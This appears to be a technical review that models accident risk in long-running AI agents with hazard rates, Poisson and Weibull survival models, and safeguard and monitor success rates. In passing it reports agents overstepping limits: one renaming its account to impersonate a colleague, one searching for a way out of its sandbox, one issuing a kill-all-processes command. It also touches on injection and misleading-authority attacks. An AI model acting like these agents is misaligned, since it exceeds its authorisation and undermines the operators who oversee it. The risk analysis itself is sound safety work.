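# Stochastic models of accident risk in long-running AI agents

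## From hazardous event to accident in a long agent run

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program, called the harness, that gives the model tools, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps issuing commands and reading their output until the job ends or something stops it. The instruction might be to find out why a nightly software build fails and repair it. A run (some authors say episode or execution) is the continuous work from instruction to ending. A run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

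During a run, an agent may do something dangerous, such as deleting the wrong files or paying an invoice twice. Safeguards catch some of these actions and miss others. Stochastic models of accident risk assign probabilities to a dangerous action occurring, to each safeguard working, and to somebody undoing the damage, then combine them to give the chance of an accident over a run of a given length. Engineers have long used such models for machinery, and medical statisticians for patient survival, but both agents that run for days and the use of these models on them are new.

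### How long agents now work alone

The most quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives, for each AI model, the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success, measured by the time a skilled human needs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put that length at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The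 full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Figures from daily use look lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) found that, at a success rate of 80%, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI had measured in-house and 41 times Google's. Much of that gap probably comes from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. METR itself cautions that they are cleaner than most paid work.

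METR says explicitly that none of these numbers is the time an agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The evidence on running time is patchier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act without supervision for hours, days or even weeks. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) let an agent spend ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a human checked on it once a day. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, presented this as three days' work for every one by a human, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed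 out that the figure counts running time, whatever the agents produce. Running time is more useful for estimating accident risk, since an agent that achieves nothing can still delete things. Total running time can also grow faster than elapsed time, because researchers often keep several sessions going at once, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes.

A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but most of an agent's actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Nijkamp and colleagues name four things that a long task outlasts: the context window (the text a model can take in at once), the life of a computer process, the interval between a human's visits, and the time until some component breaks. Their ten-day campaign went through 211 wake-ups and 47 context resets. After a reset, the agent has only what it or its harness wrote to a file, so it can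 lose a constraint mentioned in passing, such as "leave the live server alone." In this campaign, the agent kept track of its task every time, with an architecture designed for the purpose. Nijkamp and colleagues call this an existence proof from a single deployment.

### The chain, followed through one case

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a test server by deleting old database tables. Months earlier, someone copied the wrong address into a settings file, so the agent connects to the production database, which holds live customer orders. Two hours into the run, the agent writes a command that would delete forty tables there.

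That command is a hazardous event, meaning a situation or action in a run that could lead to harm if nothing stops it. What happens next depends on the safeguards, which include anything that prevents, detects, blocks or undoes a hazardous event. If the company gave the agent a read-only password, the database rejects the command. Otherwise, an alarm may come from a monitor, a safeguard that watches the agent's actions or reasoning and is often a second language model.

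Detecting a hazardous event does not by itself prevent harm. Deleting the tables takes perhaps four seconds. A monitor that checks each command before it executes can pause the run in time, but one that reads the log every ten minutes will detect the deletion only after the tables are gone. The company can then only try to restore the data. If last night's backup loads cleanly, the company loses only this morning's orders, and it loses nothing if the payment provider kept a copy of them. An accident is a hazardous event that gets past every safeguard and causes real harm, which here means the permanent loss of orders.

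The numbers in this example are also invented. Out of 100 such commands, the monitor detects 80, and in 60 of those 80 cases the pause comes in time. That leaves 40 deletions, of which the backup fully repairs 30. The other 10 become accidents, so each hazardous event has a one-in-ten chance of becoming an accident. The backup's success rate of 30 in 40 applies only to deletions that the monitor failed to stop, which may well be harder to repair than most. A company that tested its backups on ordinary deletions would not have measured this rate.

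Real chains are less tidy than the invented case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) annotates failed runs with much the same links (origin, propagation, detection, response, consequence) and places the origin at the earliest fault that leads to the failure. In the invented case, that could be the moment the agent accepts the address in the settings file, long before it writes any command. Starting the clock there gives the monitor two hours to detect the problem, while starting it at the command gives four seconds. Luck can also break the chain. OpenAI describes an agent that issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out without executing. That counts as a hazardous event but not as an accident.

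### Hazard rate, survival function and exposure

The chain covers what follows one hazardous event. A model of a whole run also needs to describe when such events come. Write $T$ for the step at which the first one occurs. The hazard rate at step $k$ is the chance that it occurs at that step, given that it has not occurred earlier:

$$h(k) = P(T = k \mid T \ge k).$$

The survival function is the chance of getting past step $k$ with no event at all, $S(k) = P(T > k)$. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the chance of coming through that step cleanly:

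$$S(k) = S(k-1)\,\bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr).$$

Suppose the company could run the database job 1,000 times, each time stopping the count at the first hazardous event.

| Step | Runs with no event so far | First event at this step | Hazard rate | Survival function after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request and the settings | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2. Run the test suite | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
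| 3. Delete old tables | 990 | 99 | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| 4. Restart the server | 891 | 9 | 1.0% | 88.2% |
| 5. Write a report | 882 | 0 | 0% | 88.2% |

The hazard rate at step 3 is 99 out of 990, because ten runs are no longer counted by then. Exposure, the amount of activity over which something can go wrong, is the sum of the second column here, 4,763 steps. Dividing the 118 events by that exposure gives about 2.5 events per 100 steps, an average that doesn't match the rate at any of the five steps. If the table counted accidents instead of hazardous events, one minus the survival function would be a run's accident risk up to that step.

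In clock time, the hazard rate is the chance of an event in a very short interval divided by the length of the interval, which gives a number per hour. This number can exceed one. For example, a rate of two per hour means that the event typically arrives within the first half hour or so.

Safety engineers and statisticians use the word "hazard" differently. In safety engineering, a hazard is a dangerous thing or condition, such as the wrong address in the settings file, and a hazardous event is something that happens during the run. In statistics, a hazard rate is a number attached to a step or an hour for whatever event is being timed, even a welcome one such as the agent finishing its job. A "high hazard" in a paper on agents may therefore mean that a great deal could go wrong, or only that some event will probably happen soon.

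The mathematics comes from survival analysis, where the event is often a death and time is measured from diagnosis or treatment, and from reliability engineering, which deals with equipment such as pumps and relays and adds calculations for protective devices. A basic quantity in reliability engineering is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. These methods do not transfer perfectly to agents. One hour of a pump's life resembles the next, at least for a while, and a retried operation in ordinary software is the same operation. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates its request afresh on each retry, so the second attempt may differ from the first in form and content. They also allow the next step to depend on the whole history of the run, which the simplest models rule out.

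### What to count as the length of a run

A hazard rate is always per something, and modellers of agents have at least six candidates.

| Unit | What it tracks | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Clock hours | Time in which a person or monitor could step in | Waiting counts as much as working |
| Steps | Decisions by the model | Listing a folder weighs as much as deleting it |
| Tool calls | Contact with files, networks and services | One call can launch a script with hundreds of commands |
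| Attempts | Repeated tries at one obstacle | Later tries build on what earlier ones revealed |
| Human working time | Difficulty of the task | It has no fixed relation to how much the agent does |
| Safety-critical opportunities | Moments at which harm is possible | Somebody has to decide beforehand which moments count |

The choice of exposure unit can change which agent appears more dangerous. For example, two agents might each produce one hazardous event in every ten runs and issue 20 commands per run that can alter the production database. A run takes the fast agent one hour and 400 tool calls, and the slow agent four hours and 100 tool calls. The fast agent's rate of hazardous events is then four times the slow agent's per hour but a quarter of it per tool call, and the two rates are equal per command that can alter the database.

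Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run that shows the same effect. An agent in a simulated software company had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited for 81 turns until the run ended. The run comprised 98 actions over 22 minutes and made two changes to the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Renaming the account was outside what the task authorised, so the rate was one unauthorised change per 98 actions, or one per two outside changes. Had the harness ended the run when the waiting began, the same conduct would have given a rate of one per 17 actions, nearly six times as high.

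Failures can also make a run longer. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. An analyst who finds more hazardous events in longer runs therefore has to ask which caused which. A run can also use many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, without involving complex decisions. Runs on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, though the individual decisions are simple.

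Human working time is the most familiar unit, but it is probably the worst measure of exposure. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. That is right for difficulty, but an agent that works through all of them has had 1,000 tasks' worth of chances to go wrong. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human timings add further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the timings are off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the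 speed of the trend barely changes.

Safety-critical opportunities come closest to what a risk model needs, because they exclude waiting and folder listings. They are also the hardest to count. OpenAI reports cases in which each step looked acceptable but the sequence was not, and no list of dangerous single commands would have identified those steps.

### Failing a task and causing harm

Most of the available data on agents concern success and failure at tasks, but failure rates are not accident rates. Wang and colleagues give definitions that separate the two. In their definitions, a task has a goal, a set of conditions that must stay true, a set of authorised actions and a budget. Task completion depends only on whether the goal holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorised and that the conditions stayed true. In a safe termination, or safe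 stop, the agent gives up or asks a human instead of exceeding its limits.

An agent can complete its task or fail at it, with or without causing an accident. An agent asked to free up disk space can do so but destroy customer orders in the process, which is a completed task and an accident. An agent that fails to find a file and reports this harms nobody. The agent that renamed its account failed at its task and also left behind an out-of-scope effect, a change in the world that the operator had not authorised. This hurt no one because the company was simulated. It would have been an accident only if it had caused harm, as it might have in a real company by locking out a colleague or sending confidential messages to the wrong account.

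The difference limits what we can learn about accidents from collections of failed runs. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, 92 contained no action that touched a shared or third-party system. These were question-answering and programming jobs in sandboxes, sealed environments where an agent can do little damage, and they say that such records cannot show how harm reaches the outside world. METR's curves have a similar limit. They can show that a model fails half the time on week-long tasks, but they do not separate failures that end in a request for help from those that end in a deleted database.

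A benchmark that scores only completion counts a safe stop as a failure. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way out. Training an agent to give up less often may raise both its completion rate and its accident rate.

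## How accident risk grows with the length of a run

The simplest model of a whole run uses three numbers: how often hazardous events occur, how often a safeguard detects one, and how often the response then contains it. The model leaves out the agent's task and progress. Real agents are more complicated, but the formula is short enough to check by hand, and published models of self-driving cars, financial agents and whole economies have much the same formula at their core.

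### Random arrivals and imperfect safeguards

The standard model for events that come at unpredictable moments is the Poisson process. It has a single parameter, the rate $\lambda$, which is the average number of events per hour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows how to build one out of coin tosses. Divide each hour into short slots and toss a biased coin in every slot, with heads meaning that an event occurs. Then halve the slots and the chance of heads, over and over, so that the average stays at $\lambda$ per hour. If $T$ now stands for the length of the run in hours, the chance of exactly $n$ events approaches

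$$P(N = n) = \frac{(\lambda T)^n e^{-\lambda T}}{n!},$$

and the chance of none is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Because the tosses are independent, the process has no memory. An agent that has worked for 50 hours without an event is exactly as likely to have one in the next hour as an agent that has just started. In other words, the hazard rate is constant.

Safeguards detect each hazardous event with probability $d$, and the response contains a detected event with probability $c$, so each event becomes an accident with probability $q = 1 - dc$. If the safeguards' success with one event does not depend on the other events or on their timing, the accidents also form a Poisson process, with the lower rate $\lambda q$. In the coin picture, each head leads to a second toss that decides whether the event becomes an accident, and the two tosses together work like a single toss with a smaller chance of heads.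 The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also prove that the accidents and the contained events are independent of each other. A week full of successful interventions is therefore no sign that an accident is near to someone who already knows $\lambda$ and $q$, though it is evidence of a high $\lambda$ to someone who doesn't.

The chance of at least one accident in a run of $T$ hours is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one accident}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda q T}.$$

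In an invented example, hazardous events arrive at $\lambda = 0.02$ per hour, or one every 50 hours on average. The safeguards detect 95% of them and contain 90% of those they detect. The probability that a hazardous event becomes an accident is then $q = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.145$, so accidents arrive at $\lambda q = 0.0029$ per hour.

| Length of run | Expected number of accidents | Chance of at least one |
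|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0029 | 0.3% |
| 8 hours | 0.023 | 2.3% |
| 100 hours | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1,000 hours | 2.9 | 94% |

At first, risk is almost proportional to time, so an eight-hour run has nearly eight times the risk of a one-hour run. At 100 hours the risk is about 25%, four points below the 29% that a proportional increase would give. The difference arises because some runs have two or more accidents, and each of these runs is counted only once in the last column. Later hours are as risky as early ones, since each hour adds the same 0.0029 to the expected number of accidents, which never levels off.

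We can also split $q$ into events that go undetected, $(1-d)$, and events that are detected but not contained, $d(1-c)$. These come to 0.05 and 0.095 here, so about two-thirds of the accidents follow events that the safeguards detected. A perfect monitor would lower $q$ only to 0.10, whereas perfect containment would lower it to 0.05. A backup that sometimes repairs the damage, as in the database case, multiplies $q$ by the share of failures it cannot repair.

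### A hundred short runs or one long one

A one-hour run in this example avoids an accident with probability $e^{-0.0029}$. A hundred such runs all avoid one with probability $e^{-0.0029 \times 100} = e^{-0.29}$, the same as for a single 100-hour run. Risk in this model depends on the total hours run, so limiting each run to one hour does not reduce it if the total stays the same.

Statistics per run can easily hide the risk per hour. The 100-hour run is 87 times as likely to include an accident as the one-hour run, although an hour of either is equally dangerous. They can hide the risk per attempt in the same way. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* treats the number of retries an agent may make as exposure, so a violation rate measured under one retry limit is not the chance of a violation on each attempt.

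Exposure can also be an amount of computing. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models AI incidents as a Poisson process in which each incident has an independent chance of becoming a loss for the whole economy. The chance of such a loss is $1 - e^{-\xi X}$, where $\xi$ is a constant and the exposure $X$ is the total computing capacity that AI agents divert from their owners' work to unauthorised tasks.

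Run length itself affects accident risk if the hazard rate changes during a run, for example because the agent loses track of its instructions, or if damage carries over from one hour to the next. In a 100-hour run, an agent that saves a wrong server address in its third hour may act on it for the remaining 97 hours. An agent that restarts every hour with a clean settings file would act on it for less than an hour. But if each new run inherits the files of the last, the wrong address remains after the restart, and shortening the runs does not reduce the risk from it.

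### Counting steps instead of hours

Agents that handle customer requests work in short sessions with a few actions that matter, so it is more natural to count those actions than the hours. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, do this for agents in banking. Their unit is a session with up to $n$ consequential tool calls, each with the same chance $h$ of being harmful, which gives

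$$P(\text{at least one harmful action}) = 1 - (1-h)^n.$$

Nagaraj and Lee's formula is the discrete version of the Poisson formula, without safeguards. It treats each call as an independent trial with accident probability $h$. With their illustrative values of 12 calls and $h = 0.004$, the chance of an accident is 4.7% per session. They write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk when $h$ is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double, 9.2% for 24 calls, because each additional call adds slightly less risk than the one before.

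Risk can accumulate even without a constant $h$. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts safety-critical opportunities and lets the chance of a violation at each one depend on everything that has happened in the run. If this chance never falls below some floor $\epsilon$, whatever the history, the agent gets through $n$ opportunities without a violation with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a floor of one in a thousand, the chance of getting through 1,000 opportunities cleanly is at most 37%, and the chance of a violation approaches 100% as the number of opportunities grows. The opportunities don't have to be independent, but the floor is necessary because the total risk could level off below 100% if the agent became safer fast enough during the run. The paper counts a run as unsafe even if somebody later repairs the damage, so its violations correspond to hazardous events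 in this report, not accidents.

### Fleets

When several agents work independently, their accident rates add. Fifty agents working eight hours a day put in 400 agent-hours. At the invented rates above, the company should expect 1.16 accidents a day. The chance of at least one accident on a given day is 69%, although each agent's own daily risk is still 2.3%.

The Poisson assumption is easier to defend for a fleet than for one agent. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, the sum of many independent streams of events tends to look like a Poisson process even if the individual streams do not, provided that each contributes only a little. Events close together in time then usually come from different agents and are unrelated. Security analysts add rates in the same way. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) convert the chance that attackers exploit each software flaw into a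 daily rate, sum the rates over an organisation's computers to get a total $H$, and calculate the chance of at least one attack in $T$ days as $1 - e^{-HT}$. This calculation assumes independence, which may not hold for agents built on the same AI model.

Large fleets also turn small probabilities per run into many accidents. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, human review at full strength still lets through an irreversible catastrophe, such as a large transfer that nobody can recall, in about 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is 660 catastrophes. A limit of one in a thousand sessions would permit 1,000. The parameters are invented, but the number of accidents that any per-run safety target permits depends on the number of runs.

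### From probability to expected loss

An accident can lose one customer's order or every customer's account. To account for this difference, risk analysts multiply the probability of harm by its severity and its reach, meaning how many records, accounts or dollars the action can affect. For long runs, the expected number of accidents, $\lambda q T$, should replace the probability of at least one, since two accidents do more harm than one. If each accident in the running example costs \$10,000, the expected loss is \$29 per hour, regardless of the run's length.

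Nagaraj and Lee adapt this product from banking, where expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount outstanding. Their severity term contains the factor $1 - \psi$, where $\psi$ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected, so this factor is the same as $1 - dc$. A modeller can count the safeguards as reducing either the probability of accidents or their severity, but counting them in both places would make the example's expected loss almost seven times too small.

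Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a similar product, whose middle factor is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. They show that if every bad output that executes causes harm, this factor equals the chance that a bad output executes. A company can influence and measure that chance through approval steps and the speed of its off switch. Srivastava and Sah have to assume that automating more of the work does not change the failure rate.

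Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost \$440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum of \$500 million and an assumed 90% chance of harm, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. A single event can't support this estimate, because the calculation treats one actual loss as a long-run average. The case better illustrates severity. If the losses accrued evenly, the firm lost almost \$10 million a minute, and stopping the failure after five minutes would have limited the loss to about \$49 million.

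Multiplying the averages of the separate factors also underestimates the expected loss when the factors rise together. In the banking simulation, attackers target 3% of sessions. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action per call from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the loss from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the reach by 2.5. The product of the averages is \$838 per session, but the expected loss is \$1,775, 2.1 times as much. Attacked sessions make up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The size of the gap depends on the invented inputs, but the product is too low whenever the conditions that make harmful actions more likely also make them worse.

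### The precedent from self-driving cars

Road safety researchers had already developed a version of this model in which an accident requires both a hazard on the road and a failure of the car. A vehicle braking sharply ahead is usually harmless if the car notices it, and failing to notice other vehicles is harmless on an empty road. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats hazards and failures separately.

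The simulated car moves between a few states. From normal driving it enters a hazardous situation, which it either detects at once or misses. A missed hazard may pass by itself, turn into an accident, or be detected late, when braking may no longer help. The model stops once an accident occurs. The rate of hazards comes from recordings of human drivers on German motorways, with a hazard defined as a moment when a collision could be less than five seconds away. On average, hazards were 18 seconds apart.

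If the car had a one-in-10,000 chance of overlooking a hazard, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2%. At five in 10,000, it was about 8%. The filtered Poisson formula gives nearly the same answer. Allowing for their duration, about 160 hazards begin per hour, or 1.46 million over the whole period. At the higher miss rate, the car overlooks 730 of them. If about 1.1 in 10,000 of those overlooked hazards end in an accident, which is the lowest rate the researchers considered, the expected number of accidents is 0.08.

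Small failures in responding to hazards mattered far more. When even a correctly recognised hazard had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an accident, the risk over 9,100 hours rose above 80%, because the car recognises nearly all of its 1.46 million hazards. False alarms and the length of time the car overlooked a hazard made hardly any visible difference. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that overlooked hazards may be different from the rest and more difficult, which their model does not allow for.

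For AI agents, $\lambda$ describes the agent and its surroundings together. The same coding agent will have a low rate in a sandbox and a higher one on a server where somebody has left a wrong address in a settings file, so a rate measured in one place may not hold in the other. The comparison with driving is imperfect, because a road hazard lasts a few seconds whether or not the car detects it, while a wrong address stays in the file until someone corrects it. Agents can also create dangerous situations for themselves, for instance by looking for a way around a blocked command.

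### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats all hazardous events as one type. It still works when there are several types, because their accident rates add, but it can fail when the mix of types changes. Suppose the 0.02 events per hour consist of 0.019 ordinary ones, of which 10% become accidents, and 0.001 that no safeguard can stop. The overall accident rate is still 0.0029 per hour. If a new assignment doubles the rate of unstoppable events, the number of hazardous events rises by only 5%, but the number of accidents rises by 34%. A model with a single $q$ would predict a 5% rise in both.

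Tests with agents suggest that types do differ this much. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on about 33,000 runs with planted dangers. Misleading cues about authority, which might get an agent to pay the wrong party, reached the agent in 74% of runs and led to the bad action in 48% of those. For injected instructions, the figures were 53% and 20%. When the planted cue or instruction never reached the agent, the agent still took the bad action in 7% of authority runs and 0.2% of injection runs. Differences in severity are another reason to keep types separate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against pooling self-driving cars' rare collisions with the much more frequent disengagements of the automated system.

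Events are not independent if one makes another more likely. An agent that has misunderstood the state of a project may take several wrong actions in a row. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models this with an incident rate that jumps after each incident and then decays towards a baseline. Misunderstandings and wrong actions can each raise the rate of the other.

When hazardous events cluster, the predicted risk can be too high or too low, depending on how the company estimated $\lambda$. If the example's events arrive in bursts of five, with one burst every 250 hours on average, their average rate is still 0.02 per hour and the expected number of accidents in 100 hours is still 0.29. But the accidents now tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one falls from 25% to about 20%, while the chance of several accidents rises. A company that counted every event would therefore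 overestimate the chance of having any accident. One that stopped counting at the first event in each run would instead measure the rate of bursts, about 0.004 per hour, and predict a risk of less than 6%.

Shaffer and Voicu give an example with a much larger overestimate. Fifteen flaws in the same web framework each have a 2% chance of being exploited. The chance that at least one is exploited is 26% if they are independent, but about 2% if attackers exploit either all of them or none.

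The safeguards' success rates can also mislead, because a log contains only what the safeguards detected. Shaffer and Voicu point out that a control which stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the other 30% will look almost perfect in its own records. In the running example, a company that relied on its monitor's log would record 0.019 events per hour, all of them detected, and estimate the 100-hour risk at 17% instead of 25%.

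The assumption of a constant accident rate can also fail, because the rate sometimes differs between runs. In the banking simulation, the average chance of a harmful financial action is 0.93% per call. If every session were alike, the chance of at least one such action over 12 calls would be 10.6%. If an attack lasts for the whole session, the chance is 7.3%, because the harmful actions are concentrated in the few attacked sessions. Rates also change as developers update the software. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, events per mile fell by about 7% a month for the self-driving company Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, so an old estimate would have overstated the later risk.

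If the rate changes within a run and the company knows how, it can replace $\lambda T$ in the formula with the rate added up over the whole run. Fifty hours at 0.01 followed by fifty at 0.03 carry the same 25% risk as a hundred at 0.02. But a company that watched only the first fifty hours and assumed the rate would stay the same would predict 13%. If the two halves were reversed, it would predict 35%.

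## Whether failure becomes more likely as a run goes on

A company that has watched an agent for fifty hours has to guess whether the next fifty will be as dangerous. The hazard rate could fall if most trouble comes from misreading the job at the start, or rise if early mistakes lead to later ones. Accidents are too rare to show which happens, so researchers have debated the pattern for task failure, which is more common. They have mostly used the same public data from METR.

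### A half-life for agents

METR's data record how often each AI model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, measured in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation for the drop in success on longer tasks. An agent, he suggested, has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

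$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is METR's 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

A constant failure rate also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He made no formal test, but drew exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter fewer.

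Ord suggests that the failure rate is constant because a task consists of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. Wang and colleagues give the usual example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and so has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A constant rate implies that agents are poor at repairing their own mistakes. It also implies that, as in a Poisson process, the chance of failure at any point doesn't depend on how long the agent has already run, which Ord called surprising in something that reasons.

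People did not fit the constant-rate pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. Ord put the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the discrepancy is larger than he stated. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart may mix people of different ability.

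### The case for a falling rate

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve has a second parameter, the shape $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The scale $s$ stretches or compresses the curve. The hazard rate is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so it falls with time if the shape $k$ is below one, stays constant if $k$ equals one, and rises if $k$ is above one. The table below shows three invented agents, each with a 50% horizon of one hour.

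| Shape $k$ | Hazard rate when time doubles | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falls by 24% | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 1 | stays the same | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | doubles | 96% | under 0.01% | 7 minutes |

A low shape is therefore good for very long tasks and bad for short ones. If accidents followed such curves, doubling the length of a run would multiply the expected number of accidents by 1.5, 2 or 4, depending on the row.

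Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below one for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found this consistency across models convincing and concluded that agents' hazard rates fall systematically during a task. He remained cautious about the extremes of the curves. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. The two curves agree near the middle, where most of the data lie.

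### How a mixture of tasks can imitate a falling rate

In a footnote to his first paper, Ord had already given the main objection to his second conclusion. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the pooled success rate can make the hazard rate appear to fall even when each task has a constant hazard rate.

Suppose that agents attempt 2,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. Of the runs still going, a constant 10% of those on easy tasks and 50% of those on hard tasks fail each hour.

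| Hour | Easy runs at the start | Hard runs at the start | Failures in the hour | Pooled hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 340 | 24% |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 206 | 19% |
| 4 | 729 | 125 | 135 | 16% |

The pooled rate nearly halves because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. After one hour, 1,400 runs survive and 64% are on easy tasks. After four hours, 719 survive and 91% are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve fitted through those two points would have $k = 0.76$, although the true value for every task is one. Survival analysts have known about this effect since the 1970s. They call such differences in risk between tasks or patients frailty, because frail patients tend to die first and leave a healthier group behind.

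METR's data come from separate tasks of different lengths, not from following runs hour by hour. The arithmetic is the same if each length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The agents in the example would then succeed at 70% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

A related confusion affects attempts to predict failure early in a run. Wang and colleagues point out that in one pooled dataset, the published accuracy was calculated almost entirely by comparing runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions were barely better than chance, so the predictor was mostly distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones.

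Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how little a success curve can establish without repeated runs. The log-logistic curve that METR fits is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Zhao lets each task have its own difficulty and its own Weibull curve, all with the same shape $k$, and proves that a suitable mixture of difficulties can produce METR's curve for any $k$ equal to or greater than $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$, the same pooled curve can come from tasks with a falling rate ($k = 0.8$), a constant rate ($k = 1$) or a steeply rising one ($k = 2$). More tasks would not help, because the three curves are identical.

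A success curve therefore sets only a lower limit on $k$, so Hamilton's 0.6 means that the true shape is at least 0.6. In Zhao's model, a $\beta$ above one rules out constant and falling rates. Published horizons show whether $\beta$ exceeds one, which happens when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

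### What two runs of the same task reveal

Running each task more than once supplies the missing information. In Zhao's model, a task of length $t$ with difficulty $Z$ has a success probability of $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this,

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k},$$

which is the chance that a single run succeeds at an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This holds for every $Z$, so it also holds for the average over all tasks, whatever the mix of difficulties. On a chart whose horizontal axis shows $\log_2$ of task length, where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$.

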